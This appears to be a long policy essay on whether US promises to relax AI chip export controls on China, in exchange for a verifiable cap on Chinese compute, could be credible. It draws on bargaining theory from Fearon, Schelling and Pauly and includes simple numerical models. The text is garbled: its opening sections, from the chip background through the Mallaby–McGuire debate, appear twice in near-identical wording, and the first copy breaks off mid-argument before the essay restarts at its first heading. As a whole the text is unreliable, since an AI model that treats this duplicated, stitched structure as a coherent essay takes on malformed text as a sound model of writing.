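# The Credibility of US Promises to Relax AI Chip Controls on China

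## The bargain, the chips and who controls their sale

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors on which companies build and run systems such as ChatGPT. It does this through export controls, which require sellers to get the US government's permission before sending certain goods to certain countries. Some writers have proposed that Washington ease these controls in exchange for binding limits on China's AI computing power that the United States could verify. Such a deal would run for years, so China would have to believe that the controls would stay relaxed after it had kept its side. It has reasons to doubt this, including the US policy reversals of 2025 and 2026 and the fact that, in early December 2026, Congress was close to writing chip restrictions into law.

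Relief here means any easing of US controls on AI chips, whether by granting a licence or by suspending, changing or repealing a rule. A compute limit is a binding cap, which the US can check, on the computing power that China may own or use for AI.

### Why the number of chips matters

An AI model is a very large table of numbers. Engineers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers slightly after each pass. Running the finished model means passing a user's question through the same table. Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does many multiplications at once, with fast memory beside it to supply the data. The total number of operations, called compute, is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. A country with a given stock of chips therefore has a limited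 amount of compute to divide between training new models and running existing ones.

Longer training runs can make up for a shortage of chips only to a point. Chris McGuire worked on China and technology at President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In the council's spring 2026 podcast debate, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said China could in theory gather enough compute for a leading model by letting one training run go on for two years. But he thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the chips to finish such a run in any reasonable time, unless America sold it a lot of them. He estimated that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, on generous assumptions. He also estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times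 as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would reach seventeen times within two years on Huawei's own roadmap. McGuire helped to build the controls and wants them tighter, but the direction of the gap is not much in dispute.

The number of chips a country has limits how much it can train and run, but does not determine how good its models are. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and Chinese laboratories can also train their models on the answers of stronger American ones. McGuire concedes that this technique, known as distillation, helps them keep up. His opponent in the debate, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. When the two men spoke, a Chinese company could also lawfully train a model on rented American cloud computers without having the chips in China, so a compute limit has to cover what China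 uses as well as what it owns.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, makes chips of very different strength. The H20 is a cut-down model that Nvidia designed to fit under earlier US limits. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia's specifications list each chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI work. The H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second, the H200 about 1,979 trillion and the B200, a standard Blackwell chip, about 4,500 trillion. By that measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and the B200 about fifteen times as fast. Peak speed somewhat overstates the more powerful chips' advantage in running a finished model, because memory speed then matters more and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

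### Who can change a control

US export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using equipment mostly from five American, Dutch and Japanese companies. McGuire says that nobody can currently design American technology out of the advanced chip supply chain. The first Trump administration used this authority against Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration later applied it to China as a whole.

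The authority to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which only Congress can amend or repeal. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out the goods that need a licence for each destination. BIS can change these rules without a vote in Congress. A BIS licence covers only a particular exporter shipping stated goods to a stated customer.

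BIS also chooses whether to refuse license applications by default, under a presumption of denial, or to decide each on its merits, under case-by-case review. Moving a chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market while the chip stays on the control list. The H200 relief of early 2026 took this form. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers and a 25 percent charge on the price.

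BIS answers to the president through the commerce secretary, so a president can quickly tighten or loosen rules and licences within the statute. He cannot repeal a statute, and if he vetoes a new one, Congress can override him with two-thirds of both houses. His officials may also disagree with one another. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish, with Trump acknowledging both views.

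An announced policy change may leave the law as it was. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled where advanced chips could go worldwide. Brookings writes that the Trump administration repealed the rule that May. A year later, McGuire said that the administration had decided not to enforce the rule and had not replaced it, so it was technically still on the books. The difference matters a great deal to Beijing in judging what relief is worth, because officials can resume enforcing an existing rule without writing a new one.

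### What each side would give, and when

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes and rejects a broad version of the trade called "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease chip controls and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). A compute limit is a narrower demand and probably easier to check, because large numbers of AI chips sit in big buildings that draw a lot of power, whereas a safety measure may be only a habit inside a company.

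Accepting a ceiling on compute makes sense for China because it would get American chips before the ceiling limits it. If McGuire's figures are near the truth, a ceiling well above China's present stock would constrain it little at first, and American chips would take it to that ceiling years before Huawei could. The ceiling would hold China back later, when Huawei's output had grown enough for China to exceed it unaided. Washington would supply chips early and get most of its benefit late.

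Neither government has published a plan for such an exchange, so the order of steps here is inferred, largely from the definitions. At the start, Beijing would have to declare how many AI chips it holds, where they are and how much computing it rents abroad, and let Washington check the count, because a ceiling means little without a starting figure. Washington would have to put its relief into legal form and state which chips it covered, how many, and for how long. Later, China would have to stay under the ceiling while its own industry grew, and continue to allow checks. The United States would have to keep approving shipments, spare parts and software, and not withdraw the relief by another route, such as a new rule on rented computing.

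Neither side could sensibly fulfil all its commitments first. China would have much less reason to accept the ceiling if America delivered all the chips at the outset, and it could not take back what the inspectors had learned if it opened its data centres at the outset. Delivering a batch of chips for each stage that the inspectors confirm would help with both problems, though each side would still be exposed to the other's next decision.

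Beijing seems to want relief, or did. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese, by Singer's account, sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. The talks achieved little. A columnist in Townhall (2026) met Communist Party advisers and heads of Chinese AI laboratories, who all complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to compute, then about US blacklists of named firms. This is a single report by an admirer of Trump's policy, but it fits Singer's account of Geneva.

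### The argument over trading chips

Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is the best-known advocate of a trade. He supported the controls in 2022 but changed his mind. He now thinks China can get around them through smuggling and rented cloud computers. He also thinks the premise behind them was too simple, because even if one country reached self-improving AI first, its law firms and armies would still need years to put it to use. His main objection to the controls is that if the United States treats China as the enemy, it cannot easily recruit China to help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. He is particularly worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download, strip of their safeguards and keep for good. He notes that the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT could cut off attackers in Mexico who used them, but nobody can cut off someone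 using a downloaded model.

Mallaby's proposed bargain borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons got civilian nuclear technology on condition that they did not build a bomb. The two AI powers would agree to restrain dangerous open models, and would supply AI to others on condition that they do the same. In an interview quoted by Domino Theory, a news site, he called the export controls "an act of aggression" and said that Washington should be open to compromise on them. He does not ask for a ceiling on Chinese compute as part of this safety pact.

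McGuire replies that a world in which the two countries manage AI jointly would be far riskier than one in which America has a long lead. He says that Chinese officials regard arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. He also doubts that concessions are needed to secure cooperation on safety, because no government wants a model in circulation that helps people make biological weapons. Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on code locks for nuclear warheads during their rivalry, with no advanced technology transferred in exchange.

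I would grant him the last point for incident hotlines and testing standards, where each side gains from its own good behaviour.

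## The bargain, the chips and who controls their sale

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors on which companies build and run systems such as ChatGPT. Under export controls, sellers need the US government's permission to send certain goods to certain countries. Some writers have proposed that the United States ease these controls if China accepts binding limits on its AI computing power that the United States could verify. Such a deal would run for years, so China would have to believe that the easing would last after it had kept its side. It has reasons to doubt this, including the US policy reversals of 2025 and 2026 and a Congress that in early December 2026 was close to writing chip restrictions into law.

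Relief here means any easing of US controls on AI chips, whether by granting a licence or by suspending, changing or repealing a rule. A compute limit is a binding cap, verifiable by the United States, on the computing power that China may own or use for AI.

### Why the number of chips matters

An AI model is a very large table of numbers. Engineers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers slightly after each pass. Running the finished model means passing a user's question through the same table. Both training and running consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does a great many of these operations at once, with fast memory beside it to keep it supplied with data. The total number of operations, called compute, is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. A country with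 a given stock of chips therefore has a limited amount of compute to split between training new models and running existing ones.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, worked on China and technology at President Biden's National Security Council. He helped to build the chip controls and wants them tighter. In the council's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast debate from the spring of 2026, he said China could in theory gather enough compute for a leading model by letting one training run go on for two years. But he thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 the country would lack the chips to finish such a run in any reasonable time, unless America sold it a lot of them. He estimated that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, on generous assumptions. He also estimated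 that Huawei's best chip was about five times weaker than Nvidia's best, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times within two years on Huawei's own roadmap.

The number of chips available to a country limits how much AI it can train and run, but does not determine how good its models are. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and Chinese laboratories can also train on the answers of stronger American models, a shortcut called distillation that McGuire concedes helps them keep up. His opponent in the debate, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. At the time of the debate, a Chinese company could also lawfully train a model on rented American cloud computers, so a compute limit has to cover the chips China uses as well as those it owns.

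Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, designed the H20 as a cut-down chip to fit under earlier US limits. The H200 is a full-strength chip from the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia's specifications list peak speeds in eight-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI work, of about 296 trillion operations a second for the H20, 1,979 trillion for the H200 and 4,500 trillion for the B200, a standard Blackwell chip. By that measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and the B200 about fifteen times as fast. Peak speed somewhat overstates the bigger chips' advantage in running a finished model, because memory speed matters more for that task and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

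### Who can change a control

US rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, on equipment mostly from five American, Dutch and Japanese companies. McGuire says that nobody can design American technology out of the advanced supply chain. The first Trump administration used these rules against Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration then applied them to a whole country.

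The authority to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which only Congress can amend or repeal. Under the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which goods need a licence for which destinations. BIS can change these rules without a vote in Congress. It also issues licences, which are narrower than rules because each one permits a particular exporter to ship specified goods to a specified customer.

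BIS also chooses whether to judge license applications under a presumption of denial, which means refusing them by default, or case by case on their merits. Moving a chip from the first policy to the second can open a market while the chip stays on the control list. The US relaxed controls on the H200 this way in early 2026. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on exports to China at half the volume that goes to American customers and a 25 percent charge on the price.

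BIS answers to the president through the commerce secretary, so a president can quickly tighten or loosen rules and licences within the statute. He cannot repeal a statute, and two-thirds of both houses can override his veto of a new one. His officials may also disagree with each other. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish, with Trump acknowledging both views.

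An announcement that a chip control has been dropped may not change the law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled where advanced chips could go worldwide. Brookings writes that the Trump administration repealed the rule that May. But McGuire said in spring 2026 that the administration had only decided not to enforce it and had not replaced it, so it was technically still on the books. This difference matters a lot to Beijing when it judges what relief is worth, because US officials can start enforcing an existing rule again without writing a new one.

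### What each side would give, and when

A broad version of the trade is called "chips for safety", which Singer (2026) defines as the United States easing chip controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger AI safety measures. Singer rejects this trade in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. A compute limit is a narrower demand and probably easier to check, because large numbers of AI chips sit in big buildings that draw a lot of power, whereas a safety measure may be just an internal company practice.

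China could benefit from accepting a ceiling on its compute in exchange for American chips, because it would get the chips before the ceiling constrained it. If McGuire's figures are roughly right, a ceiling well above China's present stock would limit Beijing little at first, and American chips would bring China to that ceiling years before Huawei's could. The ceiling would constrain China later, when Huawei's output had grown enough for China to exceed it unaided. Washington, by contrast, would supply chips early and get most of its benefit late.

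Neither government has published a plan for such an exchange, so the order of steps is inferred, though much of it follows from the definitions. First, Beijing would have to declare how many AI chips it holds, where they are and what computing it rents abroad, and let Washington check the count, because a ceiling means little without a starting figure. Washington would have to put its relief into legal form and state which chips it covered, how many, and for how long. Later, China would have to stay under the ceiling while its own industry grew, and keep allowing checks. The United States would have to keep approving shipments, spare parts and software, and not withdraw the relief by other means, such as a new rule on rented computing.

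Neither side could sensibly fulfil its whole part of the bargain first. China would have much less reason to accept the ceiling once America had delivered all the chips, and it could not take back what inspectors learned if it opened its data centres at the outset. Delivering a batch of chips for each stage that inspectors confirm would help with both problems, though each side would still be exposed to the other's next decision.

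Beijing seems to want the export controls relaxed, or at least did. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while by Singer's account the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The talks achieved little. A columnist in Townhall (2026) who had met Communist Party advisers and heads of Chinese AI laboratories heard them list their complaints in the same order: export controls, then limits on remote access to compute, then US blacklists of named firms. This is one report from a supporter of Trump's policy, but it fits what happened in Geneva.

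### The argument over trading chips

Mallaby, who is also a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2022 but has since changed his mind. He thinks China gets around them through smuggling and rented cloud computers. He also thinks a premise behind them was too simple, because even if one country reached self-improving AI first, law firms and other users would take a long time to put it to work. His main objection is that a United States that treats China as the enemy cannot easily recruit it to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. He worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download, strip of their safeguards and keep for good. He notes that the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT could cut off attackers in Mexico who used those models, but nobody can cut off someone using a downloaded model.

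Mallaby's proposed bargain borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. The two AI powers would agree to restrain dangerous open models and would supply AI to other countries on the same condition. In an interview quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he called the export controls "an act of aggression" and said that Washington should not regard them as beyond compromise. In return for concessions on them, he wants a safety pact, which need not cap Chinese compute.

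McGuire considers a world in which the two countries manage AI jointly far riskier than one in which America has a long lead. He says that Chinese officials regard arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. He also doubts that America needs to offer China anything in return for cooperating on safety, because no government wants a model at large that helps people make biological weapons. Washington and Moscow cooperated quietly on code locks for nuclear warheads in the middle of their rivalry. That reasoning works for hotlines and testing standards, where China gains from its own good behaviour, but much less well for a compute limit. Limiting its own computing power is not plainly in China's interest, so Beijing would want something in return, most obviously chips. Another of McGuire's concerns does apply to a compute limit. If America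 shared its chips and then fell behind, he argues, it would have little reason to trust China to keep its side of the deal.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, also wants tighter controls alongside talks. It argued in a May 2026 policy paper that the United States and its allies could perhaps lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of the controls, and that this would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. Domino Theory summarises the reasoning: if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and a long American lead would suit its business whether or not it made anyone safer, so the argument deserves scrutiny, though it may still be right.

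Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, wrote that Anthropic's paper does not explain why deeper safety engagement would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher controls. He added that a strategy that publicly casts Chinese progress as theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Events since then give him mixed support. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met anyway, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. So leaders will still talk under tighter controls, but it remains to be seen whether technical experts will be candid with one another,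 which is closer to what Triolo had in mind.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions how much access to chips is worth in a bargain. It argues that smugglers get around the controls, that better algorithms and model design reduce the need for computing power, and that much of the gain from AI comes from spreading it through an economy, for which smaller models are often enough. Chatham House would prefer governments to combine controls on large training runs, cloud access and the use of finished models. If it is right, the proposed exchange is worth less to both sides, because Beijing would concede less for chips and a compute limit would restrain Chinese AI less. Yet Chatham House accepts that the controls do seem to limit the computing resources of Chinese firms, and McGuire observes that those firms keep saying so themselves. Compute therefore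 still has bargaining value, though that value may be falling.

Others would leave chips out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls. The Brookings commentary of February 2026 favoured selling more chips for commercial reasons, on the premise that AI progress had reached a plateau. That premise looked weaker by May, when Singer described models that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades. The commercial case for selling remains, but once Washington has sold a chip, it can no longer trade that chip for a limit.

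### Where the talks stand

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In Washington in late September, they agreed to make it a standing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the questions the summit did not settle. VOA noted that when Bessent set out plans for the dialogue on 10 November, he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

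Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but, KJZZ reported, gave no details.

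The United States took a hard line on chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the treasury secretary says the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, says Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

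These accounts report no chip relief or compute limit among the outcomes from September or November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the unfinished business is tariffs and the trade truce. Washington has not offered chip relief, so the question for now is how credible such an offer would be.

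## What makes a promise of relief credible

A promise is credible to the extent that its recipients expect the promiser to keep it. For chip relief, Beijing must judge whether Washington will keep its promise some years from now, when China has already declared its chips, admitted inspectors and stayed under the ceiling. By then Washington will have had much of what it wanted. Beijing has to guess what American officials will want at that point and what they will be free to do.

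A sincere promise is not necessarily credible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's support for chip sales is probably genuine, but Beijing can infer little from it about who will hold his job in 2030. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats in good faith and then changed their minds when the time came to act, and the same can happen with promises.

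A consistent record can make a promise less credible. Two presidents in a row have kept America's best chips from China, which makes an offer to sell them harder to believe. A government can also keep its word while its conduct varies. The cap on H200 exports is tied to US sales, so a bad year for Nvidia at home would cut shipments to China.

Legal force matters because it changes what a later official must do to back out of a promise, but it doesn't determine whether the promise is credible. If McGuire is right, the AI Diffusion Rule kept its legal force after Washington decided not to enforce it. Trump's talk of selling China no chips at all has no legal force, yet Beijing has little reason to doubt it.

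### The commitment problem

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Freedom of action usually helps a government, but it hurts when the government wants others to rely on its promises. Because BIS can easily rewrite its rules, it can grant relief quickly, but that relief is also hard to trust.

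Promises of reward can also be harder to use than threats because they require continuous action. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, gives a Cold War example. A Soviet attack on Western Europe would have killed American soldiers stationed there, so an American response was close to automatic. A promise of economic aid for every year without an attack would have required the US to keep delivering the aid. Chip relief resembles the aid, since someone has to approve shipments year after year.

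In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational governments might fail to make a deal that both would prefer to fighting. One reason is that each side hides its strength or resolve and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot show that it won't. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace, even though both understand the situation perfectly.

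Fearon's treatment of shifting power is closer to the chip case. Suppose state A's chance of winning a war against state B is p₁ this year and p₂ in every later year. The winner takes everything in dispute, worth 1 a year, and war costs B an amount c. The discount factor d is the weight a state puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. Even if A hands over everything this year, B does better to fight at once when

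d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²

With d = 0.9, the left side is slightly negative if A's chances rise from 30 to 33 percent, and B does not attack. If they rise to 40 percent instead, the left side is 0.06, and B attacks unless war would cost it at least six years' worth of the whole stake. A's good intentions make no difference, because B knows that once A is stronger, A will be able to demand more and B will have to give way.

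A deal to relax chip controls would itself change the balance of power between the two countries. This matters even without a threat of war, since the alternative to a deal is that the controls stay in place and Huawei builds what it can. Fearon describes Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use them to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that harmed both countries. After several years of relief, China might have a smaller chip industry than it would otherwise have built, and engineers who had worked mainly with Nvidia's software. Washington could then ask for a lower ceiling, or for something unrelated to AI, in return for shipments it had already promised. The chips would also strengthen China, so Washington has a similar worry that China would later press for more.

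Fearon notes that territory causes war in this way only if the states cannot divide it finely enough, so that even the smallest transfer produces a sudden jump in one side's strength. Powell (2006) went further and argued that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems. Fearon's qualification helps the chip trade because chips are easy to send in batches, but what inspectors learn about China's data centres is much harder to divide into small steps.

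Repeated dealing also makes a promise more credible, because a government that loses a year's shipments can retaliate the following year. This is less reassuring to anyone who expects the first country to build superhuman AI to gain a permanent advantage, since an official who shares that expectation would put little weight on keeping the other side's goodwill. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to the race to build such AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

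### Assurance

An assurance is a promise that compliance will bring a reward, or at least no punishment. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, wrote that a threat works only with a "corresponding assurance", because a victim who expects to suffer either way has no choice to make. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats this as a neglected kind of commitment problem. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that lifting sanctions ends a punishment, and that scholars too often class it with bribes and other inducements. Chip relief fits this description quite well because the controls are already hurting China. Pauly, following Schelling, thinks a promise to stop a punishment is harder to make believable than a promise not to start one.

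In the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017), threats are widely useful because they win a better deal within the range that both sides prefer to war. Assurances are needed only where war would follow without them, either because the parties place too little value on intermediate outcomes or because power is shifting. Exchanging chips for a ceiling shifts power by design, so an American offer would need an assurance as well as the threat of continued controls.

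Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercing state's power and its reputation for restraint. Power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily make further demands after the target complies. A state earns a reputation for restraint by leaving compliant targets alone.

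They tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. The participants acted as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. In every version, China had agreed with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another island chain, but some participants read that it had kept to the deal and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

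Participants who read that China had kept the earlier deal rated its assurance about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale. This information had no detectable effect on how seriously they took its threat. Cebul and colleagues estimate that it made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points and lowered that of the assurance by about 0.2. On balance, it made participants less willing to resist, but Cebul and colleagues warn that this effect might reverse when the threat is already fully believed and extra power mostly frightens the target.

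The American position in chips may be such a case. Beijing does not doubt that Washington will withhold Nvidia's best products, so further shows of strength would add little to the threat and could still damage the assurance. But the experiment is weak evidence about the chip dispute. Its participants were ordinary Americans judging an invented Chinese promise, whereas the chip deal requires Chinese officials to judge an American promise with real money at stake. The reputation effect was statistically significant but small, accounting on its own for about 2 percent of the variation in how people rated the assurance. The experiment's most useful result is that even one past deal, kept or broken, changed those ratings.

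Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can settle doubts about what a government is like, but does not remove a commitment problem unless the government values its reputation so much that it would no longer gain from breaking the deal. They also note that some reputations, such as Trump's for volatile foreign policy, belong to a leader and might or might not pass to a successor.

Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem that what a government does to make its threat more believable makes its promise to hold back less believable. In the counts he collects, American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time. He also counted statements in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

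Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying, and most of them apply to chips. One is that a coercer may attach several demands to a single punishment. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme to escape sanctions, because they expected the sanctions to continue over apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed a sanctions law. Washington also has many disputes with Beijing, including over Taiwan, human rights and China's support for Russia. If it can tighten chip controls over any of them, China could keep to a compute limit and still face tighter controls because of another dispute.

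Events elsewhere can have the same effect. In August 2023 the United States agreed to let Iran use $6 billion of frozen oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran released them in September and the money went to Qatar. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any, even though Iran had kept its side of the deal.

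Pauly's last reason concerns what a concession reveals. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, which could expose the smugglers, show Washington how much its controls had missed and invite tighter ones. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a nuclear proliferation scholar whom Pauly cites, calls this the cheater's dilemma, since admitting to cheating makes the other side suspect there is more to find. Pauly's remedy is for the coercer to show the target how much it already knows. Washington could share its own estimate of China's smuggled chips before asking Beijing for a figure, though doing so might expose intelligence sources.

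### How much risk Beijing could accept

Pauly observes that assurances don't have to be perfect, because every concession is a bet. Libya's leader Muammar Qaddafi took that bet in 2003 when he gave up his nuclear programme, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. The worst odds at which a deal is still worth taking depend on what the target stands to gain and lose, as a small model illustrates.

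Suppose relief is worth B a year to China and the compute limit costs it C a year. If Washington revokes the relief, China suffers a one-off loss L. L covers data centres built around Nvidia hardware, software that engineers have to rewrite, and sales that Huawei missed while the relief lasted. Chips already delivered stay in China, which reduces L. The revocation risk h is the chance per year that Washington withdraws relief even though China has kept its side. As before, d is the weight on next year relative to this year.

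Write V for the value of the deal to China at the start of a year in which it is still running. China gets B − C that year. The next year, with probability 1 − h, the deal is still in force and again worth V. With probability h Washington has revoked it, and China takes the loss L, drops the limit and is otherwise where it would have been without a deal, which counts as zero. So

V = (B − C) + d[(1 − h)V − hL]

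and, solving for V,

V = [(B − C) − d·h·L] / [1 − d(1 − h)]

The bottom line of the fraction is always positive, so the deal is worth taking whenever the top line is not negative. China therefore accepts when

B − C ≥ d·h·L

The yearly gain has to cover the expected loss from a revocation next year. If B = 10, C = 6, L = 20 and d = 0.9, the gain is 4 and the expected loss is 18h, so China can tolerate a revocation risk of up to about 22 percent a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published estimates of B, C or L. Doubling L to 40 or raising C to 8 would halve the tolerable risk to about 11 percent.

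If the risk of reversal is 22 percent a year, relief has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a four-year presidential term, yet China would still break even by accepting it. A deal without a guarantee can therefore be worth accepting, unless its yearly gain is small or its collapse would cause very large losses.

The same arithmetic illustrates the assurance dilemma. If Washington tightened controls before making its offer, relief might be worth 12 to China instead of 10, and the tolerable risk would rise to 33 percent. But if the tightening also convinced Beijing that America wanted to hold it down whatever it did, its estimate of h might rise from 20 to 35 percent. China would then refuse the offer, even though the relief was worth more than in the offer it would have accepted before the tightening.

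The model assumes that the risk of revocation is the same every year and unrelated to the size of the loss, but Washington is probably most likely to revoke relief in a crisis, when losing chips would hurt China most. If half of all years were calm, with a risk of 10 percent and a loss of 15, and half were tense, with a risk of 34 percent and a loss of 25, the average risk of 22 percent and average loss of 20 would pass the test. But the expected loss, calculated separately for calm and tense years, then averaged and discounted, would be 4.5 against a gain of 4, so China should refuse. The model also treats China as a single careful decision-maker, although party leaders, Huawei and the firms that rent out computing power would count gains and losses differently.

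The model also leaves out alternatives to US chips. In *Contra Schelling*, the political scientist Brantly Womack argues that power to act is now spread so widely, and issues are so connected, that coercion by a dominant state works less well than in the Cold War. In the model, this would mean a smaller B as Chinese firms found other sources of computing power, so they would have less to fear from revocation and less reason to accept a limit.

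### Relief that ends only if China cheats

Washington must be able to withdraw relief if China breaks the ceiling, but not for any other reason. Binding itself completely, as Schelling's early idea suggests, would remove the obvious penalty for cheating, but if Washington could withdraw relief whenever it liked, Beijing would have to rely on its goodwill. In Pauly's metaphor, a coercer can reassure its target by breaking its stick or locking it away, but the target may then stop fearing punishment.

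A US promise of relief is much harder to make credible when verification is doubtful. If everyone could see whether China had cheated, the problem would largely be one of drafting terms and making American officials stick to them. Relief would lapse when inspectors found computing power above the ceiling and continue when they did not. But suppose a data centre draws more electricity than its declared chips should need, and inspectors cannot rule out the operator's explanation that the cooling system is inefficient. An administration might revoke relief in good faith or to look tough before an election, and Beijing would have no reliable way to tell which.

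Outsiders could not tell either, which makes reputation a weaker safeguard. A government that visibly breaks its word weakens its position in later negotiations, but the damage is much smaller if it can point to an ambiguous power reading.

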